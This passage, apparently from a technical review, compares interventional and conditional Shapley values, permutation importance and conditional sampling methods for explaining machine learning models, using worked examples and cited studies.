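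That is a fair description if the analyst is free to train a better model. If the task is to explain a fixed model, the analyst also has to explain its behaviour in empty regions, and replacing the model does not do that. The causal argument establishes that the interventional value function measures the average output after someone sets some inputs by hand, but not that the outputs for children with licences help to explain the prediction for an adult.

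### What SHAP computes by default

SHAP's current documentation for tree models cites Janzing and colleagues, but the default method depends on what the user supplies. Since version 0.47, the default setting has been "auto", which computes interventional values if the user provides a background dataset. Otherwise, it uses a "tree-path-dependent" method, which follows each tree and weights the branches by the number of training rows that went down them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* classes this method as a form of conditional expectation. Two analysts with the same trees can therefore get different credits if only one of them provides a background dataset.

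For models of any other kind, SHAP's general-purpose explainer replaces a missing feature with the values it takes in the background dataset, which is the interventional approach. For linear models, SHAP's "Independent" and "Partition" options are interventional, and its "Impute" option is conditional. The "Independent" option uses at most 100 background rows unless the user raises the limit.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also reports that researchers once treated interventional values as a relatively easy approximation, and that some later came to prefer them because they assign zero to unused features. The paper's own analysis still relies mainly on conditional values.

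### How the modified model's hybrids turn into credit

The row x = (0.5, 1.5, 0) is not unusual, since about one row in nine has a gap of at least 1 between x1 and x2. The jump is inactive here, and both planted models return 1.0. In the base model, x1 gets all the credit.

In the modified model, x3 still gets nothing, because it is at its mean and plays no part in the jump. That leaves four values to compute, one for each combination of x1 and x2:

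| Known | Average of 2·x1 | Inputs that trigger the jump | Value v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.16% | 0.008 |
| x1 = 0.5 | 1 | 7.3% | 1.365 |
| x2 = 1.5 | 0 | 30.9% | 1.544 |
| Both | 1 | 0% | 1.000 |

Each value is the average of 2·x1 plus 5 times the share of inputs that trigger the jump. Averaging over the two orders in which x1 and x2 can become known gives

x1: ½ × [(1.365 − 0.008) + (1.000 − 1.544)] = 0.41

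x2: ½ × [(1.544 − 0.008) + (1.000 − 1.365)] = 0.59.

So x2 gets more credit than x1 for a prediction that equals 2·x1 exactly. Nearly all the distortion comes from the third line of the table. With x2 fixed at 1.5, the jump occurs whenever the background row has x1 below −0.5, and 31 per cent of rows do. Among real rows with x2 = 1.5, only about 0.2 per cent have a gap wide enough to trigger it.

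Like x2's permutation score, this credit describes the function accurately but explains this prediction poorly. With x1 at 0.5, almost any realistic value of x2 would have left the output at 1.0. The two planted models agree on more than 99.8 per cent of real rows, yet they divide the credit for this prediction quite differently, so someone could change a model's explanations by altering its output only where there are no data.

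The error also varies from row to row:

| Row | Output | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.00 | −0.004 |
| (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 3.0 | 3.59 | −0.59 |

The jump is symmetric in x1 and x2, and a hybrid is more likely to trigger it when the known value is far from zero. Where the jump is inactive, the credit for x2 is close to half the difference between v's jump component with only x2 known and the same component with only x1 known. The credit is positive when x2 is further from zero than x1, negative when x1 is further, and almost zero when they are equally far. Checking a few rows like (1, 1, 0) would therefore miss the effect. Averaging the credit for x2 over all the data would also miss it, because the positive and negative values cancel exactly. Averaging the absolute credits would reveal it.

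Two implementation choices also affect the credits. With a random sample of 100 background rows, the credit for x2 at (0.5, 1.5, 0) varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Drawing each missing feature separately changes the credits to 0.02 for x1 and 0.20 for x2. They add up to only 0.21 because the starting value has risen to 0.79, and x1 has lost almost all its credit although its coefficient is still 2.

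### A credit of 448 for a house valued at 6

Trained models can produce far larger distortions. The Boston Housing regression that Borgonovo and colleagues fitted with products of pairs of features had implausibly large permutation scores, and its Shapley values were also extreme. House 63 had a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, but the SHAP value of its property-tax rate was 448.

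The mean house value is about 22.5, so by efficiency the credits for this house should total about −16.5. The other twelve features must therefore have a combined credit of roughly −465. Across all houses, credits for the tax rate ranged from slightly below zero to 448, and credits for highway access ranged from about −400 to just under 10.

Borgonovo and colleagues then plotted the individual predictions behind the 448. Several were far outside the range of real house prices, and one was about −1000, or minus one million dollars. The tax rate received so much positive credit because the model sometimes returned hugely negative values when the rate came from another house, and restoring the correct rate then raised the output enormously. The regression's high accuracy on test data did not reveal this problem.

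Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that the Shapley values are unreliable. The values may well be correct for the regression's function, as the credits are for the modified model, but a homeowner who asked why the model priced the house at 6.0 would learn nothing useful from them. Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect for their neural network and random forest.

The two marginal scores also ranked the regression's features differently. Permutation importance put the share of land zoned for large plots first, followed by the tax rate and highway access. The Shapley values ranked the tax rate and highway access highest and the zoning share fourth. Both scores depend on the model's outputs for impossible houses, but Shapley values also use inputs in which most features come from another house.

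### Do people find interventional credits more useful?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight Shapley variants with people who used them to make decisions. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets covering maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. In each review, a participant saw a model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest credits and short written reasons derived from them. The participant then judged whether the case was a risk, stated their confidence, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The interface stayed the same throughout, and participants did not know which variant they saw.

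The table gives odds ratios for the three relevant variants. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

| Variant | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Interventional, separate draws | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy. Participants rated the version with separate draws as the clearest, although it produces the most off-distribution inputs. Conditional values and two other variants raised confidence without improving decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to trust a model too much.

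They suggest that separate draws scored well on clarity because credits that are true to the model are easier to understand. The rest of the table gives this little support, since ordinary interventional values are true to the model in the same sense but were rated slightly less clear than conditional values.

Approximation error also weakens the comparison with conditional values. The experimenters trained neural networks to approximate each variant's credits quickly. These networks identified the correct top feature in 80 per cent of cases for interventional values and 82 per cent with separate draws, but in only 63 per cent for conditional values. Participants shown conditional values therefore saw the wrong top feature more often, even by that variant's own definition. The datasets also had no planted features, so a high clarity rating is not evidence that the credits were correct.

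## What does conditional permutation measure, and does it credit an unused feature?

Conditional permutation importance follows the same steps as ordinary permutation importance, except that it draws each new value from the feature's distribution given the other features in the row.

A common belief is that any score that respects correlation will credit some features the model does not use, because they carry information about the features it does use. For conditional permutation, this is false. If the model f does not depend on x2, then for any replacement x2′,

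f(x1, x2′, x3) = f(x1, x2, x3).

No prediction changes, so the loss stays the same and x2 scores exactly zero.

The proof makes no assumption about where x2′ comes from, so the zero holds in every finite dataset, even when the estimate of the conditional distribution is badly wrong.

### Why a used feature loses credit

Conditional permutation lowers the scores of correlated features that the model uses. In the base model, x1 and its replacement are independent draws from a distribution with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so their squared difference averages 0.72. Multiplying by the squared coefficient gives x1 a score of 4 × 0.72 = 2.88, compared with 8 from ordinary shuffling. The score of x3 stays at 2 because x3 is independent of the other features. For a correlation of ρ, the score of x1 is 8 × (1 − ρ²).

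| Correlation of x1 and x2 | x1, shuffled | x1, redrawn | x2, either way | x3, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2.88 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1.52 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 0.16 | 0 | 2 |

Above a correlation of about 0.87, x1 ranks below x3 despite having twice its coefficient. The credit x1 loses does not go to any other feature. Permutation scores, unlike Shapley values, do not have to add up to a fixed total. At a correlation of 0.8, the total falls from 10 to 4.88.

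*LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) scores individual rows by the average squared change in the prediction. It splits this score into the variance of the predictions across plausible replacements and the squared distance between the actual prediction and the mean of those predictions. For x1 in the row (1.5, 1.3, −0.5), the predictions have a variance of 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 and a mean of 1.58. The actual prediction is 2.5, so the squared distance is (2.5 − 1.58)² = 0.85 and the row's score is 2.29. Averaged over all rows, each part is 1.44.

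The distance from the average prediction is also what the model would lose if it had to do without x1. This explains a result that Hooker and Mentch prove as their Theorem 2. It covers linear models fitted by least squares, on data where each feature's mean is a linear function of the other features. The expected conditional score of feature j, summed over the rows i, is

2·β(j)² × Σ var(x(i, j) | the other features in row i).

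This is Theorem 1 with the feature's full variance replaced by the variance that remains once the other features are known. Theorem 2 also shows that dropping the feature and retraining the model raises the loss by half this amount. Without x1, the best model for the base model's target is 1.6·x2 + x3. Its extra error is 2·(x1 − 0.8·x2), which has a variance of 1.44, or half of 2.88. Redrawing x1 raises the loss by twice as much because the replacement adds its own random variation. Under squared error, the factor of two holds whenever both the full and the reduced model are the best possible predictors, even if they are not linear.

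The same shrinkage explains why the reference score that Borgonovo and colleagues estimated for x1 and x2 in the ten-feature test falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation between x1 and x2 rises from 0 to 0.9. The estimate is slightly off, as shown by the score of x3 in the same table, which rises from 0.1667 to 0.1756 although x3 is independent of all the other features. An exact calculation gives 0.0339 for x1 and x2. Both values are below the 0.0417 for x7, which has half their coefficient.

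### How to redraw a feature

The methods for approximating the conditional distribution of real data make different assumptions.

Strobl and colleagues introduced conditional permutation in 2008 for random forests, and their method shuffles a feature within groups of similar rows. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe the algorithm as follows:

1. Test which other features are associated with the feature to be scored.
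2. In each tree, collect every split point on those associated features and extend each split across the whole feature space, which produces a grid.
3. Shuffle the feature among the tree's out-of-bag rows, but only within each cell of the grid.
4. Average the rise in error over all the trees.

For two continuous features, the association test detects only linear relationships, so it can miss a strong U-shaped one. It also relies on p-values, which are small even for trivial correlations when the sample is large. Debeer and Strobl replaced it with a test based on each tree's split points, which reduces both problems. The user still has to set a threshold for how strong the evidence of association must be before the algorithm conditions on a feature. At the strictest setting, the algorithm conditions on nothing and returns ordinary permutation importance. The default was 0.2 in the older software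 and is 0.95 in the newer one, so two published "conditional" scores may not be conditional to the same degree.

*Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) forms the groups without using the model. It trains a separate decision tree to predict the feature from the other features, then shuffles the feature within each leaf. This works for any model, and each leaf has a readable rule and its own importance score. The method is exact only if the feature is independent of the others within every leaf, which is never quite true when the features are linearly related. In the base model, shuffling x1 within two equal groups of x2 values gives a score of 4.74. Four groups give 3.59 and ten give 3.09, still above the exact 2.88.

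In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici suggested permuting residuals. The analyst predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the rows, and adds them back to the predictions. In the example row, the predicted x1 is 1.04, so an error of −0.34 from another row produces a new value of 0.70. The method assumes the errors have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features.

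Permuting residuals can push a bounded feature outside its range. Borgonovo and colleagues prevent this by first converting each feature to a Gaussian scale, so that a value at the 90th percentile becomes the 90th percentile of a standard Gaussian. They permute the residuals on that scale and convert the results back. They prove that the altered rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence among the features.

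Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, generated without using the target. Swapping a feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. This requirement is stricter than drawing one plausible value, and it can change the score a little. With the usual Gaussian construction, the squared difference between x1 and its copy averages 0.8 instead of 0.72, so x1 scores 3.2 in the base model.

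Other methods learn the distribution with fewer assumptions about its shape. Adversarial random forests learn the joint distribution of all the features. They repeatedly train a forest to tell real rows from synthetic ones, then use it to generate better synthetic rows. Wang and colleagues estimate the conditional distribution of one feature directly, using a Bayesian sum-of-trees model called DR-BART.

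### What happens when the redraw is wrong

Molnar and colleagues tested several samplers on a known formula, x1·x2 plus the sum of ten features. They varied how x1 depended on the other features and compared x1's estimated score with its true conditional score. The table gives mean squared errors over 1,000 repetitions with 3,000 data rows each. Scores are on a different scale in each scenario, so errors can be compared only within a row of the table.

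| How x1 depends on the other features | Subgroups | Residuals | Knockoffs | Ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Linearly on x2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 37 |
| Linearly on all nine | 901 | 141 | 811 | 1,548 |
| Through thresholds, with changing spread | 1.0 | 145 | 627 | 1,156 |

Decision trees handle thresholds easily but need many splits to approximate a sum of nine features. Residuals and knockoffs overestimated the score in the threshold scenario. In a further test on trained forests, the 2008 method underestimated the conditional score in every large-sample scenario, even when the features were independent.

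A sampler can also get a feature's average score right but its scores for individual rows wrong. Wang and colleagues show this with a model that returns x1. They drew x2 from a standard Gaussian and x1 from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation |x2|. The two features are uncorrelated, but x2 determines how widely x1 varies. The correct score for a row is x1² + x2². Permuted residuals have the same spread in every row, so they give x1² + 1. Both formulas average 2 over the data, but for a row with x1 = 0.05 and x2 = 0.1, the correct score is 0.0125 and the residual method returns about 1.

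The Gaussian-transformed method did only slightly better than plain residuals on this problem, with a mean squared error of 2.49 against 2.69. The error was 1.17 for subgroups and 0.45 for both DR-BART and adversarial random forests. When x1 and x2 were jointly Gaussian, as in the base model, all of these methods had errors of 0.015 or less. (Borgonovo and Rudin co-authored both the Gaussian-transformed method and *LUCID*.)

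DR-BART had the best average rank across five planted models, but in a model with independent features its error was 0.022, compared with 0.008 for ordinary shuffling. When Wang and colleagues added up to 20 independent noise features, the error of adversarial random forests rose sharply, while DR-BART's stayed fairly stable. The noise features did not change the correct scores, but they gave the adversarial forests a larger joint distribution to learn.

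Two implementations of the same sampler can give different conditional scores. Burk and colleagues compared their R package, xplainfi, with a Python package on bicycle rental data. The ordinary permutation scores were close, but the conditional scores differed for the year and for whether it was a working day. Both packages used a Gaussian sampler, which is unsuitable for these categorical features, even coded as integers. Burk and colleagues suspect that this unsuitable use, combined with small differences between the two samplers, caused the discrepancy. The true scores are unknown, so we can't tell which package was closer.

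### Why a zero does not prove that a feature is unused

In the modified model, x2 scored 3.9 under ordinary shuffling because the shuffle often triggered the jump. Redrawing x2 given x1 keeps gaps above 2 as rare as they are in the data, at about 0.16 per cent of rows. The jump therefore switches on in at most 0.16 per cent of rows and off in at most another 0.16 per cent. Each switch changes the output by 5, so the mean squared change is just under 25 × 2 × 0.0016, or 0.08.

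If the score is instead the rise in loss against the target 2·x1 + x3 plus noise, x2 gets exactly zero. The jump occurs equally often before and after the redraw, so it causes the same average error in both cases.

| Feature | Base model, either measure | Modified model, rise in loss | Modified model, squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.96 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| x3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

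The expected rise in loss is zero here, as it is whenever x2 is independent of the target given the other features. Replacing x2 with a fresh draw conditional on those features then leaves the joint distribution of features and target unchanged, so any fixed model has the same expected loss on held-out data before and after the replacement, however heavily it uses x2.

The model x1 + x2 + x3, fitted to the same target, has equal coefficients on x1 and x2, as a model with a penalty on large coefficients might. Ordinary shuffling gives x1 a score of 2.4 and x2 a score of 1.6. Under conditional permutation, the rise in loss is 1.44 for x1 and 0 for x2, while the squared change in output is 0.72 for both. Only the change in output shows that the model uses the two features equally. The zero rise in loss for x2 correctly shows that x2 adds no accuracy that the other features could not provide,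 but it does not measure how much the model relies on x2.

The change in output can also be zero for a feature the model uses. As Wang and colleagues point out, this happens when the other features determine its value completely, or when all its plausible values give the same prediction.

The same caution applies to trained models. Burk and colleagues generated 5,000 rows from the base model's formula with a little noise, added an irrelevant fourth feature, and trained random forests. Ordinary permutation gave scores of 6.67 for x1, 0.15 for x2 and 1.82 for x3. Knockoffs, applied to another forest trained on the same data, gave 3.06, 0.004 and 1.87, with the x2 score statistically indistinguishable from zero.

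Burk and colleagues correctly interpret this as evidence that x2 is not associated with the target given the other features. It does not show that the forest ignores x2, because the expected conditional score would be near zero whether or not the forest used it. The score of 0.15 shows that a forest trained on these data does respond to x2, at least on shuffled rows.

### Redrawing a feature and conditioning on it

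Conditional permutation holds the other features fixed and redraws x2, so it gives x2 no credit if the model doesn't use it. A different kind of conditional score can credit an unused feature. It fixes x2 and lets the other features vary as they do among rows with that value of x2. When x2 is high, x1 tends to be high too, which raises the model's output.

The first-order Sobol index, a standard measure from sensitivity analysis, is the variance of the model's average output given one feature. For a model that returns x1 alone, the index of x2 is ρ², although the model never uses x2. The total-effect Sobol index is instead the average output variance that remains when all the other features are fixed, which is half the conditional permutation score.

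| Feature in the base model | First-order index (fix this feature) | Total-effect index (fix all the others) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 1.44 |
| x2 | 2.56 | 0 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 |

The first-order index ranks the unused x2 well above x3. Both indices use conditional distributions, so a reader can't tell from the word "conditional" alone whether an unused feature can receive credit. Conditional Shapley values also fix some features and let the others vary according to their distribution given the fixed ones, so they can credit x2.

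Conditional effect plots have the same property. An effect plot shows the model's average output at each value of a feature, and the conditional version averages only over rows consistent with that value. Molnar and colleagues simulated a target that depends only on x1, with a second feature, x2, correlated with x1 at about 0.72. The conditional plot for x2 sloped upwards. Separate curves for each subgroup of similar rows were flat and differed only in height.

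A conditional plot can reverse the sign of an effect. In the model x1 − 0.1·x2 + x3, with x1 and x2 correlated at 0.978, x2 has a coefficient of −0.1, but its conditional plot has a slope of about +0.88.

### Is the shrinkage an error?

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, argue that understating a correlated feature's importance is as serious a problem as evaluating the model on impossible rows. They think that when a feature contributes to the model through a separate curve, its importance should depend only on that curve. Conditional permutation doesn't meet this requirement, because the term 2·x1 scores 8 or 0.16 depending on how strongly x1 and x2 are correlated. They also note that the correlation may not last. Someone who later controls x1 and x2 separately will find that x1 has the full effect its coefficient implies, even if its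 conditional score was close to zero.

Their case against conditional permutation is theoretical. They derive the shrinkage for a linear model and leave the method out of their numerical comparisons because they consider it unsuitable as an importance measure. Their experiments therefore do not show how it compares with the score they propose on trained models.

Molnar and colleagues regard the low conditional score as correct but usually misread. It measures what a feature contributes beyond all the others, so a reader who takes it as total importance might conclude that two strongly dependent features are both irrelevant to the model. If every feature has an exact duplicate, every conditional score is zero, even for a model that predicts perfectly.

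Debeer and Strobl think that the right kind of importance depends on the decision at hand. If a clinic can afford only one of two new screening tests, it should compare how well each predicts the disease on its own. If it already uses one test and wants to add another, it should compare how much each new test adds to the existing one. A geneticist looking for causes of a disease may want low scores for genes that are associated with it only because they lie near a causal gene. However, these examples concern information about an outcome and do not settle how to describe a fixed model's reliance on its inputs.

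As a measure of reliance, 2.88 is correct for a limited range of inputs. It combines how strongly the output responds to x1 with how far x1 can plausibly move while x2 is fixed. That range shrinks as the correlation strengthens, but the output still changes by 2 for each unit change in x1. The score is therefore a misleading substitute for the coefficient, and if x3 ranks above x1, that does not mean the model responds more strongly to x3.

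For linear models, Hooker and Mentch note that one can undo the shrinkage by dividing by the share of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. In the base model, 2.88 / 0.36 recovers 8. This correction is exact only for linear models, so they consider it more reliable to remove or permute pairs of features together and then retrain.

Redrawing features as a group is a similar check that doesn't require retraining. Wang and colleagues did this for temperature, humidity and season in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. During the day, and especially in the evening rush hour, the group's score was well above the sum of the three individual scores. Most of the gap came from temperature and season, which are good substitutes for each other. However, a group score does not show which of its features the model uses. Redrawing x1 and x2 together gives a score of 8 whether the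 model is 2·x1 + x3 or 2·x2 + x3.

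## How do conditional Shapley values credit a feature the model never uses?

Conditional Shapley values start from the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | X(S) = x(S)],

the model's average output over rows that share the known values x(S). For the base model, this differs from the interventional value function only when x2 is known and x1 is missing. At a correlation of 0.8, rows with a given x2 have an average x1 of 0.8·x2. The model doubles x1, so the expected output is 1.6·x2.

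| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2·x1 | 2·x1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.6·x2 |
| x3 | x3 | x3 |
| x1, x2 | 2·x1 | 2·x1 |
| x1, x3 | 2·x1 + x3 | 2·x1 + x3 |
| x2, x3 | x3 | 1.6·x2 + x3 |
| All | 2·x1 + x3 | 2·x1 + x3 |

In half of all orders, x2 becomes known before x1 and changes the value by 1.6·x2. In the other half, x1 is already known and x2 changes nothing. When x1 comes second, it only corrects the guess that x2 allowed. The credits are therefore

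x1: ½ × 2·x1 + ½ × (2·x1 − 1.6·x2) = 2·x1 − 0.8·x2

x2: ½ × 1.6·x2 + ½ × 0 = 0.8·x2

x3: x3.

For the row (1, 1, 0), whose output is 2, conditional Shapley values give x1 a credit of 1.2 and the unused x2 a credit of 0.8. Interventional Shapley values give them 2 and 0. The efficiency property fixes the total credit, so the 0.8 given to x2 is subtracted from x1's credit.

| Row | Output | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
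|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 1.5, 0) | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

In the last row, x1 gets negative credit even though it is above its mean and has a positive coefficient. Given x2 = 1.5, the expected output is 2.4, and x1 is below its own expected value given x2.

For the same row, the modified model's conditional credits are −0.21 for x1 and 1.20 for x2, almost the same as the base model's. Its interventional credits were 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1 and 0 for the base model. Conditioning therefore removes nearly all of the jump's effect on the credits, but it gives x2 about twice the credit that x2 received from the jump under the interventional method.

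### How large the unused feature's share can be

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give a general result for the whole dataset. Their value function is the share of the output's variance that the known features explain. For a model that returns x1, with x1 and x2 standard Gaussian and correlated at ρ, the shares are

x1: 1 − ρ²/2

x2: ρ²/2.

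On its own, x2 explains ρ² of the variance. Once x1 is known, x2 explains nothing more, so its share is the average of ρ² and 0, or ρ²/2. This is 12.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, 32 per cent at 0.8 and 40.5 per cent at 0.9. With perfect correlation, the two features share the credit equally.

In the base model, the term 2·x1 has a variance of 4, which is split between x1, scoring 2.72, and x2, scoring 1.28, while x3 scores 1. Although the model never uses x2, it scores higher than x3 once its correlation with x1 exceeds about 0.71. Each score is the midpoint between the feature's first-order and total-effect Sobol indices, which are 2.56 and 0 for x2. Iooss and Prieur show that this pattern can fail when features interact. For the model x1 + x2·x3 with x1 and x3 correlated, x3 scores higher than both of its Sobol indices over a range of correlations.

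### Why the dummy property does not prevent this

The dummy property applies to v, and x2 changes v from 0 to 1.6·x2 although it never changes f.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with two binary features that are always equal and take each value with probability ½. The model returns x1. For the row (1, 1), the conditional value is ½ when neither feature is known and 1 once either is known. Whichever feature comes first raises the value by ½, so each gets ¼ when averaged over the two orders. With interventional draws, knowing x2 leaves the value at ½, so x1 gets the full ½ and x2 gets 0.

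Swapping x1 and x2 leaves the conditional values in this example unchanged, so the symmetry property requires equal credits. A model that returned x2 instead of x1 would have the same v, so nothing calculated from v alone could show which feature the model uses.

A feature can also receive large credit without being a copy of another feature. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the following example, where the model returns y² and ε is a very small probability.

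| Probability | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In nearly every row x equals 1, and knowing this barely helps predict y. But x = 5 occurs only with y = 5. For the rare row (5, 5), knowing either feature raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25, so x and y each get 11.25.

Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model of disease progression on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. They used lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement had non-zero coefficients. The other seven features still received credit under conditional Shapley values.

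Part of that credit may come from how Sundararajan and Najmi estimated v. They averaged the model's output over training rows with the same known values, but few patients share an exact measurement. If a value is unique, knowing it identifies the patient, and v equals that patient's prediction. When all ten values are unique, every feature therefore gets the same credit, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data would cause this. They tried treating values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as equal, but the credits depended on which width they chose. The diabetes result therefore confirms that unused features receive credit in practice, but the amount reflects both real correlations and errors from sparse data.

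### Copies of a feature change everyone's credit

Conditional credits also depend on which features the analyst lists. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model with features A and B, then add C, an exact copy of B. The predictions on real rows stay the same, but A comes first in a third of the feature orderings instead of half. A's credit changes, and the combined credit of B and C differs from what B had alone.

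The table applies this to the base model at the row (1, 1, 0). The function is always 2·x1 + x3.

| Features listed | x1 | x2 | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x3 | 2.00 | – | – |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.20 | 0.80 | – |
| x1, x2, x3 and a copy of x2 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| x1, x2, x3 and a copy of x1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

With one copy of x2, the two unused features together get more credit than x1. As the number of copies grows, x1's credit falls towards 0.4, the part of the output that x2 cannot predict. The interventional credits remain 2 for x1 and 0 for x2 and every copy.

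The same thing happened in the mortality model from *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the features being scored, the importance of the others fell. Kumar and colleagues note that this affects fairness audits. If a sensitive feature has an exact copy that nobody regards as sensitive, an auditor who scores both will report a different importance for the sensitive feature than one who leaves out the copy.

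### A test on the base model

Gnasso, whose simulation supplied the base model, tested how reliably one can detect x2's credit from data. The score divides the output's variance, so its correct values are the 2.72, 1.28 and 1 given above. Gnasso drew 500 rows, estimated the scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and repeated this 60 times. The conditional draws came from a Gaussian copula fitted to each sample. Gnasso also estimated a marginal version of the score with the same statistical methods. In the table, "significant" means the interval excluded zero, and "coverage" is how often it contained the correct value.

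| Feature | Conditional: correct | Average estimate | Significant | Coverage | Marginal: correct | Average estimate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.72 | 2.77 | 100% | 77% | 4.00 | 4.01 | 100% |
| x2 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 100% | 70% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5% |
| x3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 92% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The conditional score of x2 was significant in every run. Its marginal score was significant in 5 per cent of runs, about the rate expected by chance if the true score were zero. Two other features, unrelated to everything else, were almost never significant under either score.

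The conditional intervals for x1 and x2 should have contained the correct value in about 95 per cent of runs but did so in only 77 and 70 per cent. The estimates were close to correct on average, so the intervals were too narrow. This did not affect detection, because 1.28 is far from zero, but it would matter to anyone comparing two correlated features of similar importance.

Gnasso argues that the two scores suit different questions, and that the conditional one is appropriate for asking which features carry information about the prediction. That is a fair reading of the 1.28. But Gnasso also calls the conditional score a valid statement of "model-internal feature use" on the data. The base model is a counterexample, since its function does not use x2.

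### The case for conditional credits

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that the conditional value function is the natural way to represent knowing only some of the features. Under squared error, v(S) is the best guess of the model's output given the values in S. Someone told only x2 should guess 1.6·x2, while the interventional value of 0 does not use that information. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. But they judge explanations against the conditional values, so this finding cannot settle which value function to use.

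In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue more broadly for conditional values, which they call "on-manifold"; they call interventional values "off-manifold". Their main objection to interventional values is that computing them requires querying the model where it has had no training. They also argue that two models with the same output on every possible row deserve the same explanation. Conditional values guarantee this because v depends only on outputs for possible rows. The drawback is that, in the binary example, a model that uses x1 and a model that uses x2 must get the same credits.

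Frye and colleagues tested the objection on synthetic data with 20 features and a hidden value z of 0 or 1. In 99 per cent of rows, every feature was a noisy reading of z. The remaining 1 per cent were outliers, in which the first five features clustered around the opposite value. An isolation forest, an algorithm for detecting unusual rows, identified the outliers perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features received the five largest credits. Interventional values gave incorrect explanations for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional values did so far less often.

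The hybrids caused the failures because combining some features of a row where z is 1 with the rest of a row where z is 0 produces a new outlier, so the calculation compares the real outlier with artificial ones. This is strong evidence that interventional credits can explain an individual prediction badly, but weaker evidence about reliance, because the correct answer describes how the data were generated. The forest does return high outlier scores for the hybrids, and the interventional credits reflect those scores.

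In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on every subset of the ten features, 1,024 in all, and used the accuracies of those forests as the value function. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. This is expected in theory for a very accurate model, because averaging the true probabilities given some features yields the best prediction from those features. The agreement supports using conditional values to measure information, but it counts against using them to measure what a fixed model relies on, since they match what 1,024 different forests could learn from the data.

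On abalone measurements, where weights and lengths are tightly correlated, the interventional approach gave one feature a large negative share of a neural network's accuracy, while the conditional approach gave every feature a positive share. Frye and colleagues consider the negative share misleading because it suggests that the feature harms performance.

Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the application, and give an example for each side. The first is a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by credit and then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For logistic regression, however, this result follows from the algebra, because a feature's interventional credit is exactly how much the log odds change when the feature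 moves to its mean.

The second example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues generated an artificial drug response from 40 of the genes and trained a lasso model to predict it. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional credit. Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, possibly the wrong one, but conditional credits spread the importance over the whole group, which is useful to a researcher choosing genes for further tests. Chen and colleagues also found that interventional values can spread the credit if the model is an elastic net, a regression method that gives correlated genes similar coefficients.

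### An audit for a protected attribute

Suppose a lender's model is the base model, x1 is an applicant's years of credit history and x2 is their age, both standardised. A regulator wants to know whether the lender discriminates by age.

If the rule is that the model must not use age, the lender complies, and the interventional score of zero for age is correct. An auditor who relied on conditional scores would see age credited with 1.28 of the output's variance of 5, or 26 per cent, and might wrongly accuse the lender of breaking the rule. Sundararajan and Najmi warn about this mistake.

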